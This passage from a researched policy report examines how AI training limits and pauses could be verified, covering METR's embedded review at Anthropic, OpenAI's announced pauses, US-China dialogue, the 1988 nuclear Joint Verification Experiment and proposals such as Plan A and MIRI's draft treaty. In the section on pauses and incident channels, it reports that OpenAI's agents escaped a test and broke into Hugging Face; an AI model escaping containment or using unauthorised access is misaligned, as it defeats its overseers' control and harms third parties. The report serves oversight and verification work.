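Publication was the hardest point to negotiate. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but may not reveal what was redacted. Less trusted evaluators have fewer rights, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, does limited reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. According to CNA, Anthropic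 may expand SecureBio's rights.

Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The METR team's colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects also cannot see the team's work. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and decides what access they get, and it could presumably end the arrangement.

Amodei and Anthropic compare the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change course. METR's main power is to publish, so a rival developer or a foreign government would usually learn its findings at the same time as everyone else. The teams also differ in size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*,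 argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their time trying to keep up with the paperwork.

An evaluator inside the company could still establish several things about a training run that no outsider can:

| Claim | What the evaluator would need | What could limit the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A large run has not started | Records of the jobs that staff submit to the chips | Clusters that the evaluator cannot see |
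| A run stayed below a number of FLOP | Chips, running time and utilisation, or the model's size and the amount of data | Architecture is off limits, and utilisation may be uncertain |
| Staff followed the declared safety procedures | Documents, interviews and test results | Six people can check only a sample |
| The company trained nothing elsewhere | Contracts, bills and records from cloud companies | The evaluator works for one company's project, not at its suppliers |

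The restriction on architecture makes the second claim harder to check precisely. For many models, the size of a run is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of pieces of text used in training. If evaluators can't see the number of weights, they have to estimate the size from the chips. A job that occupied 100,000 H100s for 29 days would come to between 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 15 to 35% utilisation. That range is narrow enough to confirm that a run was large, but too wide to enforce a cap at 5 × 10²⁵. The company could remove this uncertainty by showing evaluators its utilisation figures.

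METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows how much readers would have to take on trust. It assesses part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. The report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR saw some of this material through other joint work and tried to mark the conclusions that depended on it, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A rival that trusted METR would learn something from such a review, but one that suspected METR of being close to Anthropic would have little to check.

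Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators employee-like access. As of mid-October, the only clear example was METR's team at Anthropic, and even there "employee-like" overstated the access. On 2 December the blogger thezvi praised both companies' commitments in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but argued that neither had delivered the full access it promised, because even companies with nothing else to hide have intellectual property to protect.

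### Could anyone check the pauses?

Developers announced pauses in 2026, so we can ask what an outsider could have verified. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight report that OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning and work on Astra, its next model, and slowed other development. In August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. In September, after another incident, it announced a broader pause in training its most capable models.

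An outsider could confirm that OpenAI had made these announcements and see which models it released later, but neither would prove that training had stopped. A release can slip for commercial reasons, and the chips can serve users while training is on hold, so a satellite image or an electricity bill might show no change. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to tell apart from serving users, because much of the work is a model attempting tasks, which is also inference. The amounts of computation are also small. At 20% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two weeks, 5% of the Grok 4 run.

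OpenAI could have made the pauses checkable with methods that already exist:

- **A definition in advance.** OpenAI would list the models, data centres and kinds of training affected, with a start date and a condition for resuming. Otherwise the company decides for itself which training prepares a model for release.
- **Hashes.** On the first day it would commit to the latest saved copy of each model and to its job records. A reviewer could later confirm that training resumed from the same copies.
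- **Suppliers' records.** The companies that own the chips would report how OpenAI used them during the pause. This matters because hashes alone cannot rule out that someone went on training a second copy.
- **An evaluator's statement.** Someone with access to the job records would publish a yes or no, with any limits on what they had been able to see.

None of this would expose weights or training methods. A company could still falsify its records, but it would also have to make them match a supplier's records and satisfy an on-site evaluator.

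Anthropic's latest announcement is easier to check. The company has delayed the start of its next pretraining run, the long first phase of training, from November to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It wants the time to better protect its weights and improve the model's behaviour, and will wait longer if the work is not finished. Small-scale research continues, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

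The start of a pretraining run is a single, conspicuous event in a company's records, and METR already works inside Anthropic. If METR stated that no such run began before January, rivals would learn more about Anthropic's delay than anyone could tell them about OpenAI's pauses. The statement would have to cover the tightly restricted clusters where Anthropic now runs its most sensitive training. Even then, METR could confirm only the start date. It is much harder to establish whether Anthropic would otherwise have begun in November, which matters because a company gives up nothing by postponing a run that was going to be late anyway.

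Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period that starts when it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During that period, it will not use the model for research on making the next generation more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. An evaluator could use access logs to see who used the model, but would still have to judge what the work was for, and research on making models reliable can also make them more capable.

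### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

A government could also ask developers to hire outside auditors. Under the voluntary White House accord, companies are to do so, and the accord covers more developers than the arrangement at Anthropic, including Google, Meta and xAI. But an auditor may review a company's internal controls without ever examining a particular training run. How much the accord helps verification will depend on what the companies let their auditors see and publish, which the first contracts should make clearer.

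Illinois has gone further in one respect. From 2028, the law will require developers to undergo annual independent audits of their compliance, according to Tam in *United States*, a summary of the new American rules. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

An annual audit suits a rule about procedures better than a limit on training. A large run can take as little as a month, so a breach could be most of a year old before an auditor arrived. Auditors also check a company against whatever document the law refers to. Thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law and keeps another as its own policy. A company could comply with the first while departing from the second, which might contain the promise its rivals cared about.

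Amodei's proposals for federal legislation would combine the two approaches. They include mandatory audits, evaluators with employee-like access, and a waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor. Mynavi News reports that under them an authority could stop training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Evaluators could then report to an authority able to act on their findings, and companies could slow down together without an agreement among themselves. Several bills in Congress contain some of these elements, but as of late November none had become law.

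## What can rival governments do before they agree to limits?

Two rival developers can hire the same evaluator, but the United States and China have no outside body that both would let into their data centres. They are therefore more likely to begin with talks, hotlines, exchanges of data or joint experiments. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures, because they make each side's conduct easier to predict without setting a binding limit. Depending on the measure, a rival can learn a lot or almost nothing about a government's intentions.

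### What makes a step informative?

A government that plans to cheat will gladly take any step that costs it nothing. An informative step has to cost such a government more than it costs an honest one, so that the two tend to behave differently. Let h be the chance that an honest government would take a certain step, and c the chance that a cheating one would. A rival that sees the step can then revise its estimate:

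new odds of honesty = old odds × h ÷ c

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the government is honest. If 95% of honest governments and 90% of cheating ones would agree to talks, agreeing to talks raises that estimate only to 41%. If 80% of honest governments but only 20% of cheating ones would let foreign engineers test a monitoring device in a large data centre, agreeing to the test raises the estimate from 40% to 73%, and refusing lowers it to 14%.

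Scholars of international relations call such a step a costly signal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of a state that mobilises troops in a crisis. Mobilising has a cost that a bluffing state might avoid, and it also leaves the state better placed to fight. The paper distinguishes four kinds of cost. A state "ties its hands" when it will bear a cost only if it breaks its word, as with a public promise. Sunk costs come at the start, whatever happens later, while instalment costs are spread over time. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the state can recover some of them depending on how it behaves. For limits on AI, a state could destroy chips (a sunk cost), host inspectors every year (an instalment cost), or build a data centre designed for inspection (a reducible cost, because the state would earn back the extra expense if an agreement followed).

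By this standard, the usual early steps differ widely:

| Step | Extra cost to a government that plans to cheat | What a rival can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Almost none | Very little about intentions, more about how the other side sees the risks |
| Incident notice | Little, since it can stay silent about a secret project | Little, unless the rival can find out about incidents in other ways |
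| Data exchange | False figures have to match sales records and later inspections | More as the rival's own means of checking improve |
| Joint experiment | The rival goes home with better tools for catching it | A lot about the method, and something about intentions |
| Unilateral restraint | It gives up progress that it wanted | A lot if outsiders can confirm the restraint, otherwise little |

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

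The United States and the Soviet Union used a joint experiment to rescue a treaty they had signed but not ratified. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 3 July 1974, they agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Each side would check the other by national technical means, chiefly seismometers outside the other's territory. A protocol also required them to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and the yields of some past explosions, but only once the treaty was ratified. In 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime.

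They then disagreed about how to work out an explosion's yield from the shaking it caused. Seismologists use a formula of roughly this form:

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

The value of a depends on the rock. The old, hard rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carried seismic waves better than the hotter rock deep beneath Nevada, so the same explosion gave a higher magnitude there. If a was 0.3 higher at the Soviet site and an analyst used the Nevada value, the estimated yield would be too high by a factor of 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like one of 250. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. Many seismologists thought the conversion from magnitude to yield was wrong. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the pattern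 of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

The administration put the uncertainty of seismic estimates at a factor of two, so a reading of 150 kilotons could mean anything from 75 to 300. It wanted to use an American method called CORRTEX, which it considered accurate to within about 30%. Technicians lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb and send electrical pulses down it. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, so the pulses return sooner. Technicians calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The method requires foreigners to work close to a nuclear weapon shortly before it explodes. Soviet negotiators preferred seismology, which they regarded as accurate enough and far less intrusive.

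In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods at each other's test sites. Specialists visited the sites in January 1988, and on 31 May the foreign ministers signed an agreement in Moscow that called for explosions with yields between 100 and 150 kilotons. On 17 August the United States set off a device called Kearsarge in Nevada while Soviet scientists took measurements. On 14 September the Soviet Union did the same near Semipalatinsk with American scientists present. Both sides measured both explosions on site and from distant seismic stations, and they exchanged data on earlier tests for calibration. The American seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström later found that, with a correction for the local rock, distant recordings of the Soviet explosion gave almost the same yield as the on-site instruments.

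The new protocol, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 1 June 1990, allowed both methods. Each side could take measurements beside any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and record such tests at three seismic stations inside the other country. The protocol also allowed inspectors on site for tests above 35 kilotons. The host could fit an "anti-intrusiveness device" to block signals that might reveal the weapon's design. The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 in September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after its signature but only 27 months after the second explosion. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, so American teams never used their new rights to measure one.

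The experiment gave each government evidence, not only from the other side's experts, of how accurate the methods were. It also settled practical questions, such as what equipment visitors could bring and how close they could go. It was a weaker test of intentions, because a government could have taken part and still exceeded the limit later. But its rival would have had better calibration data by then, which made cheating riskier.

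### Could two governments do the same with computing?

An equivalent experiment could be cheap. The host could train an agreed model on 1,000 H100s for a week, using 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation. The computing would cost about $335,000 at roughly $2 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4. The visitors would attach their own power sensors and network taps, estimate how much computing the host did, and compare their estimate with the host's records. The two teams would then swap roles in the other country.

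This would be easier than the nuclear experiment in one respect. The host in 1988 had to let foreigners near a real weapon, but an AI host could use a public model and public data, leaving little to hide except the building. The experiment could also test whether visitors can detect cheating, since neither government in 1988 tried to conceal anything from the other's instruments. The host could run an undeclared job in the data centre, without telling the visitors its size, and see whether they noticed it.

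The comparison fails because the measurements are meant to settle different questions. A 150-kiloton explosion is detectable on other continents, so Washington already knew when and where the large Soviet tests had taken place and disputed only their size. With AI, a government may not know that a training run exists. A run is also harder to measure than an explosion, which is over in an instant and has a yield that an instrument can estimate directly. Training can last for months at several sites, on chips that also serve users, and the Verifier has to add up all the computation involved. Governments would therefore learn little about the risk of a hidden data centre from a successful experiment at a declared one.

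The methods for verifying AI training are also less mature. American scientists had used CORRTEX on many of their own tests before they took it to Kazakhstan, while researchers have so far tried comparable AI devices on a few chips or in simulations. Companies own most AI data centres and would have to admit the visitors, whereas the governments of 1988 owned the weapons and ran the test sites. A 150-kiloton explosion does the same damage every year, but developers learn to train more capable models with the same number of FLOP. Governments would have to repeat the experiment as chips and training methods changed.

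### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The talks ended without a joint statement or a specific project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. After President Trump's state visit in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a new formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026).

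*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the statements that the White House and China's State Council each issued about President Xi's September visit to Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, while the State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both say the two governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the State Council's. Neither quoted passage mentions training runs, limits or inspections.

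According to China's Commerce Ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead the trade talks, set up the dialogue, and the two sides held a first session during their September consultations. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that the US administration planned inaugural talks for November, but the White House's phrase "the next exchange" fits the Chinese account better. With the trade negotiators in charge, the dialogue has leaders with direct access to both presidents, but it may also be vulnerable to disputes over tariffs or chips. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

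On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He mentioned a direct channel for serious incidents but did not say whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

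Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Reports of the meeting mention neither a separate session of the promised dialogue between their officials nor agreed rules for the channel, so it is unclear whether that session took place. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both leaders pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

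The most specific result was the unwritten understanding on human control of military AI. Bessent said the next day that it bars AI from taking major military actions on its own. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. The governments would first have to decide what counts as a major action. The understanding is weak as a costly signal, since a government that meant to ignore it could have agreed to it just as easily.

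But on 16 November, in the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Beijing objected. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes Bessent on China's "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China may buy under licence, as the country tries to build its own. If that continues, American sales records will cover a shrinking share of the chips in China. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

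### What would an incident channel need?

AI incidents usually begin inside companies, so an official who answers a hotline between two governments may know less about an incident than the caller unless companies have to report it. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel, perhaps at their existing AI safety institutions. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

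When the two governments announced the channel, it was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The experts VOA interviewed gave different thresholds. Triolo suggests notification when an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That would cover the July attack in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack might not meet that threshold. A low threshold would produce many reports and expose more of each side's weaknesses, while a high one might leave the channel unused for years and its staff out of practice.

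Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says both leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems. The best argument for the channel is that a government warned within hours could avoid mistaking an accident for an attack.

Incident notice does not verify training, however. A developer could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁷ FLOP without any accident and have nothing to report. If a secret project did have an accident, the government responsible would have a strong reason to hide it. The channel could still help indirectly over time. When a government already knows about a rival's incident from its own intelligence, it learns something about the rival's candour from whether the rival reports it.

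Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US national security official, suspects that September's limited results are already close to the most the relationship can bear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says both sides have too few institutions that can define thresholds, evaluate AI capabilities and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. It expects a process of at least one to two years, starting with narrow measures on risks both governments recognise, such as cybersecurity and the misuse of biology.

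### Building the tools before anyone needs them

Governments can develop verification technology even if their diplomats make little progress. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations in response to the AI employees' letter about pacing. IFP favours preparations that would be worth having even if the dangers turned out to be small, and does not call for a slowdown now. It proposes that the government define which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous. If companies crossed that line, the government would encourage them to shift chips and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely.

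Six of the recommendations concern verification:

- **A consortium.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, would lead it jointly with industry to build prototypes and put them into use.
- **Shared testbeds.** The consortium would arrange AI hardware on which government, companies and nonprofits could try out verification methods.
- **Prizes.** Philanthropists would pay for competitions headed by CAISI.
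- **A fully verifiable data centre.** The consortium would coordinate its construction.
- **Research programmes.** The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation would each run one.
- **Monitoring without consent.** Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign AI computing on their own.

Nobody yet knows how sensors and gateways work together across thousands of chips, with ordinary breakdowns and changing demand. Testing them in a complete data centre could show this. Testbeds and prizes would also make it easier for outside teams to attack the prototypes, as Baker and colleagues recommend. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year for all its duties, about a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates the Grok 4 training run cost.

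A purely American programme would be a weak signal to Beijing, because a government that planned to cheat might fund the same research, if only to learn how the other side's inspectors would work. The signal would be stronger if Chinese engineers could examine the designs or help test them. IFP moves in that direction by recommending that Washington use its dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification.

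MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep the dialogue more modest. They favour an exchange of technical practice without negotiations, and warn against treating it as arms control. They would leave export controls off the agenda and send technical experts along with senior officials, a lesson they draw from Geneva. The two positions are less far apart than they look, since a joint trial of a power sensor is an exchange of technical practice and also prepares verification. But governments that never discuss limits may find it hard to decide what the sensor should measure. (Whether they should prepare the tools first or commit to limits first is a question of sequence.)

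IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to lengthen the American lead and give Washington more time and leverage. This would lengthen the response window, but Beijing would probably see the controls as an attempt to hold China back, and might then see an American offer to develop verification jointly as part of that attempt.

### What can one state show alone?

A state that gets far ahead in AI might frighten its rivals into attacking first. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals. They define restraint as a state's decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it has AI systems that would make this easy. They leave aside the option of not building such systems, so their analysis concerns the use of powerful AI rather than the size of training runs. But a state that promises to limit its training has similar trouble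 convincing its rivals.

One problem with a government's public promise not to dominate its rivals is that it has to hold after the balance of power has shifted. Suppose that breaking the promise would lose the government 5 points in reputation, and that domination would be worth 30 on the same scale. An aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president who gained by breaking a promise to an adversary. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but by then they might no longer be able to.

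Intentions can also change. If today's government is certain to show restraint but each change of government brings a 30% chance of an aggressive one, there is only a 49% chance that the next two governments will both show restraint. A rival may also expect even well-meaning officials to become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance. Patell and Guest therefore put more hope in measures that change what a government can do, or what it would gain from aggression, than in those that only reveal its current wishes. Their most ambitious category is the "foreclosure guarantee", which would make an attack on others' sovereignty very difficult or impossible. The measures they examine include diplomacy, instructions to AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, hardware that prevents certain capabilities, and changes to the rules on who may use powerful systems. Some of the stronger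 options depend on technology that does not yet exist.

The task is easier if the rival is unsure of the danger. For example, it might see a 50% chance that AI could give any state such dominance, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then abuse its position, for an overall risk of 10%. If American reassurance halves the chance of abuse, the overall risk falls to 5%, which may be low enough to make a preventive war look foolish. The reassurance might also have to last only until the rival caught up. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint should be weighed against other strategies, without claiming it is the best.

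A state could show restraint by stopping a large training run, but only if outsiders could see that it had stopped. The Soviet Union suspended all its nuclear tests from August 1985 until February 1987. The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda, partly because Soviet scientists had just finished a series of tests, and the United States went on testing. Yet anyone with good seismometers could tell that the larger explosions had stopped, and in 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists from a private environmental group set up instruments near Semipalatinsk. Outsiders today have no equivalent of the seismometer for detecting a pause in AI training, so a government that paused would have to give them access from the start.

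## In what order should the steps come?

One agreement could include a chip register, a joint test of power sensors and a cap on training runs. Some steps are useless until others are complete, so part of the order is fixed. The rest is a political choice, and the main proposals differ widely on it.

### What has to come before what?

The parties have to define a rule before anyone can test compliance with it. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP is ambiguous until they decide whether it counts further training on an existing model, a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, and arithmetic in less precise number formats. If only one side counted reinforcement learning, both could report honestly and still accuse each other of cheating. They also have to decide who will rule on such disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, objects that the plan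 is only half of a deal because it explains in detail how governments would see all use of computing but includes no procedures for making decisions.

Inspectors have to find chips before they can account for what the chips do. Scher and colleagues observe that some plans leave this step out and that others assume it without saying so, for instance by proposing to fit monitoring devices to chips that nobody has located. A software update that makes chips report their location would not solve the problem, because owners could decline to install it.

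Both sides also have to vet each device before either relies on it, but they don't have to vet every device at the same time. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design on MIRI's website, separates capturing evidence, which network taps do while the chips work, from evaluating it, which can happen later. Both sides therefore have to trust the taps before a run begins, but they could finish the trusted cluster that evaluates the evidence afterwards, as long as the Prover kept the files. If time is short, engineers should vet the recording devices first, because the trusted cluster cannot recover a record that nobody made.

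Some domestic steps must also come first, because a government cannot declare training runs that its companies have not reported to it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) therefore starts with national regulation. Companies would first notify their government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments before starting them, and eventually open their data centres to auditors.

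Many of these steps can run side by side. Suppose the parties need six months to agree on definitions, four months to draw up a first register of chips (the deadline in MIRI's draft), two years to build and vet devices, and six months to install them. The steps take 40 months if done one after another. If the parties develop the devices while drawing up the register, limits that depend on devices can begin after 36 months. If engineers finish the devices before the talks start, those limits can begin after 16 months. Limits that depend only on counting chips and sending inspectors could begin after 10 months.

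The dependencies do not settle whether governments should accept weaker checks in month 10 or hold out for stronger ones, who discloses first, or whether the first partners should be allies or rivals.

### Five proposed orders

Baker et al. and Harack et al. focus mostly on devices that don't exist yet. The AI Frontiers commentary proposes sending inspectors into AI companies immediately. Plan A, from July 2026, sets out a schedule that runs to 2040. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would immediately stop large training runs and gather chips into monitored sites. Belfield would begin with American allies and turn to rivals last.

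| Order | First step | What each side reveals | When limits begin | What a party has lost if the other side stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology first | Build and test monitoring devices | At first, little beyond the designs | When the devices work, perhaps around 2032 | Money, and years without limits |
| Inspection at once | Admit foreign inspectors to AI companies | Almost everything that staff can read | As soon as inspectors arrive | Its methods, which the other side cannot unlearn |
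| Plan A | Establish control over nearly all chips | Chip locations and research methods | 2029 | The secrecy of its methods, and part of any lead |
| MIRI's halt | Register the largest clusters and stop large runs | Chip locations and how owners use the chips | On the first day | The progress it gave up, and part of any lead |
| Allies first | Allies fund a joint project | A lot to allies, selected results to rivals | Early for allies, last for rivals | Little, because rivals have promised nothing yet |

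### Do limits have to wait for devices?

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could verify some AI agreements today, such as one to pool resources for a shared project. They think governments can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme for verifying such rules needs special-purpose hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where the two sides can run checks confidentially.

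The standard behind that "no" is deliberately strict. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread a training run over many small sites at little cost, that algorithms improve quickly, that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. A treaty that left out military computing could use a less strict standard. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more optimistic, and says that inspectors could verify the amount of computing, its location, and its division between training and inference, either today or in the near future. The two judgements probably differ because a check that satisfies a regulator may not stop a determined state.

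Neither Harack and colleagues nor Baker and colleagues tell governments to postpone every commitment, and checks that rely on people could start early. Baker and colleagues argue that investment now will determine whether governments later have a few immature options or many tested ones. If the other side loses interest, a state that has only funded research will have revealed almost nothing and can still use the results. But both sides will have kept training larger models in the meantime.

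AI Frontiers' commentary proposes the reverse order, starting with inspectors to give engineers more time. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar progression for locating chips, from people who count them and install cameras to chips that prove their location remotely. The drawback is that the most revealing step comes first, so a government that withdrew after a year would keep whatever its inspectors had learned.

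Governments could avoid part of the dilemma by starting with loose limits. If a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP applied to any run lasting up to a year, about 6,300 H100s could reach it in that time at a high utilisation of 50%, so inspectors would have to account for all but about 6,300 of a country's chips. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of the largest known run, they could miss about 63,000. Chip counts and sales records might be enough to enforce the looser cap years before anyone could enforce the tighter one. A loose cap would reduce the danger less, but it would give each side practice in living under a limit.

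### Plan A's schedule

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported the plan on 9 July, its authors think that people cannot prevent superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks) but can delay it until the world is ready. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Instead:

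- **2029:** the two governments make their deal.
- **2030 to 2035:** AI systems improve under limits until they match top human experts.
- **2035 to 2040:** development pauses at that level while researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
- **2040:** development towards superintelligence resumes. If researchers have not solved alignment by then, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

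In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the deal would start with each country taking control of almost all the chips on its territory and moving them to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors may inspect. The auditors make sure that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Others watch the chip factories, so that new chips also go to whitesites. The blog says the equipment does not exist yet and would take one to two years to prepare. The blog's author has recommended grants to organisations developing it.

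The plan's estimated cost is modest. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report it as single-digit billions of dollars for the first hardware and perhaps 0.1 to 1% on top of the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. They also report that about 99% of the computing that matters for AI sits in data centres large enough for governments to declare. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were covered.

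In a country with a million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be 15,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 193 days at 40% utilisation. Kokotajlo argues that a covert project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The argument is good for the years up to 2035, when the open projects are still advancing, but weaker during the pause, when they have stopped. Over five years, the 15,000 chips could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice the computation in the Grok 4 run, and better methods would probably achieve more with each operation.

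Smuggling makes the coverage figure harder to reach. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that Beijing could easily declare. But if even 100,000 of them stayed hidden, China would need about 6.7 million chips in total for the hidden share to be as low as 1.5%.

The schedule is also tight. Engineers would have to begin in 2027 or 2028 to have the equipment ready in 2029. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI systems will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, before the scenario's deal. He and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance.

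Perhaps for this reason, Kokotajlo now favours a different first step: the United States regulates its own companies, then invites China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese developers depend so heavily on American progress that slowing the United States would also slow China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Both claims could be true if Chinese developers can quickly catch up to a paused American frontier but would advance more slowly beyond it. The United States would then lose some of its lead by limiting itself, but China would not gain an unlimited one. Kokotajlo's proposed near-term rules include a cap on the share of computing used for research, for example 20%, with the other 80% used to serve customers. A domestic auditor could check compliance without any foreign access.

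Plan A also lets the world's stock of chips keep growing during the slowdown. More chips make the slowdown more profitable, which helps to win support for it, but they also make a later race faster, so Plan A would have the parties destroy the newer data centres if the deal collapses. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips from the start, and guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The discussion also covers Plan S, a halt of more than 25 years, which the project called a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

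### MIRI's early halt

Scher and colleagues would stop large training runs first and work through the smaller clusters afterwards. Their deadlines for registering clusters closely match the time each cluster would need to break the draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 0.1 days |
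| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days |

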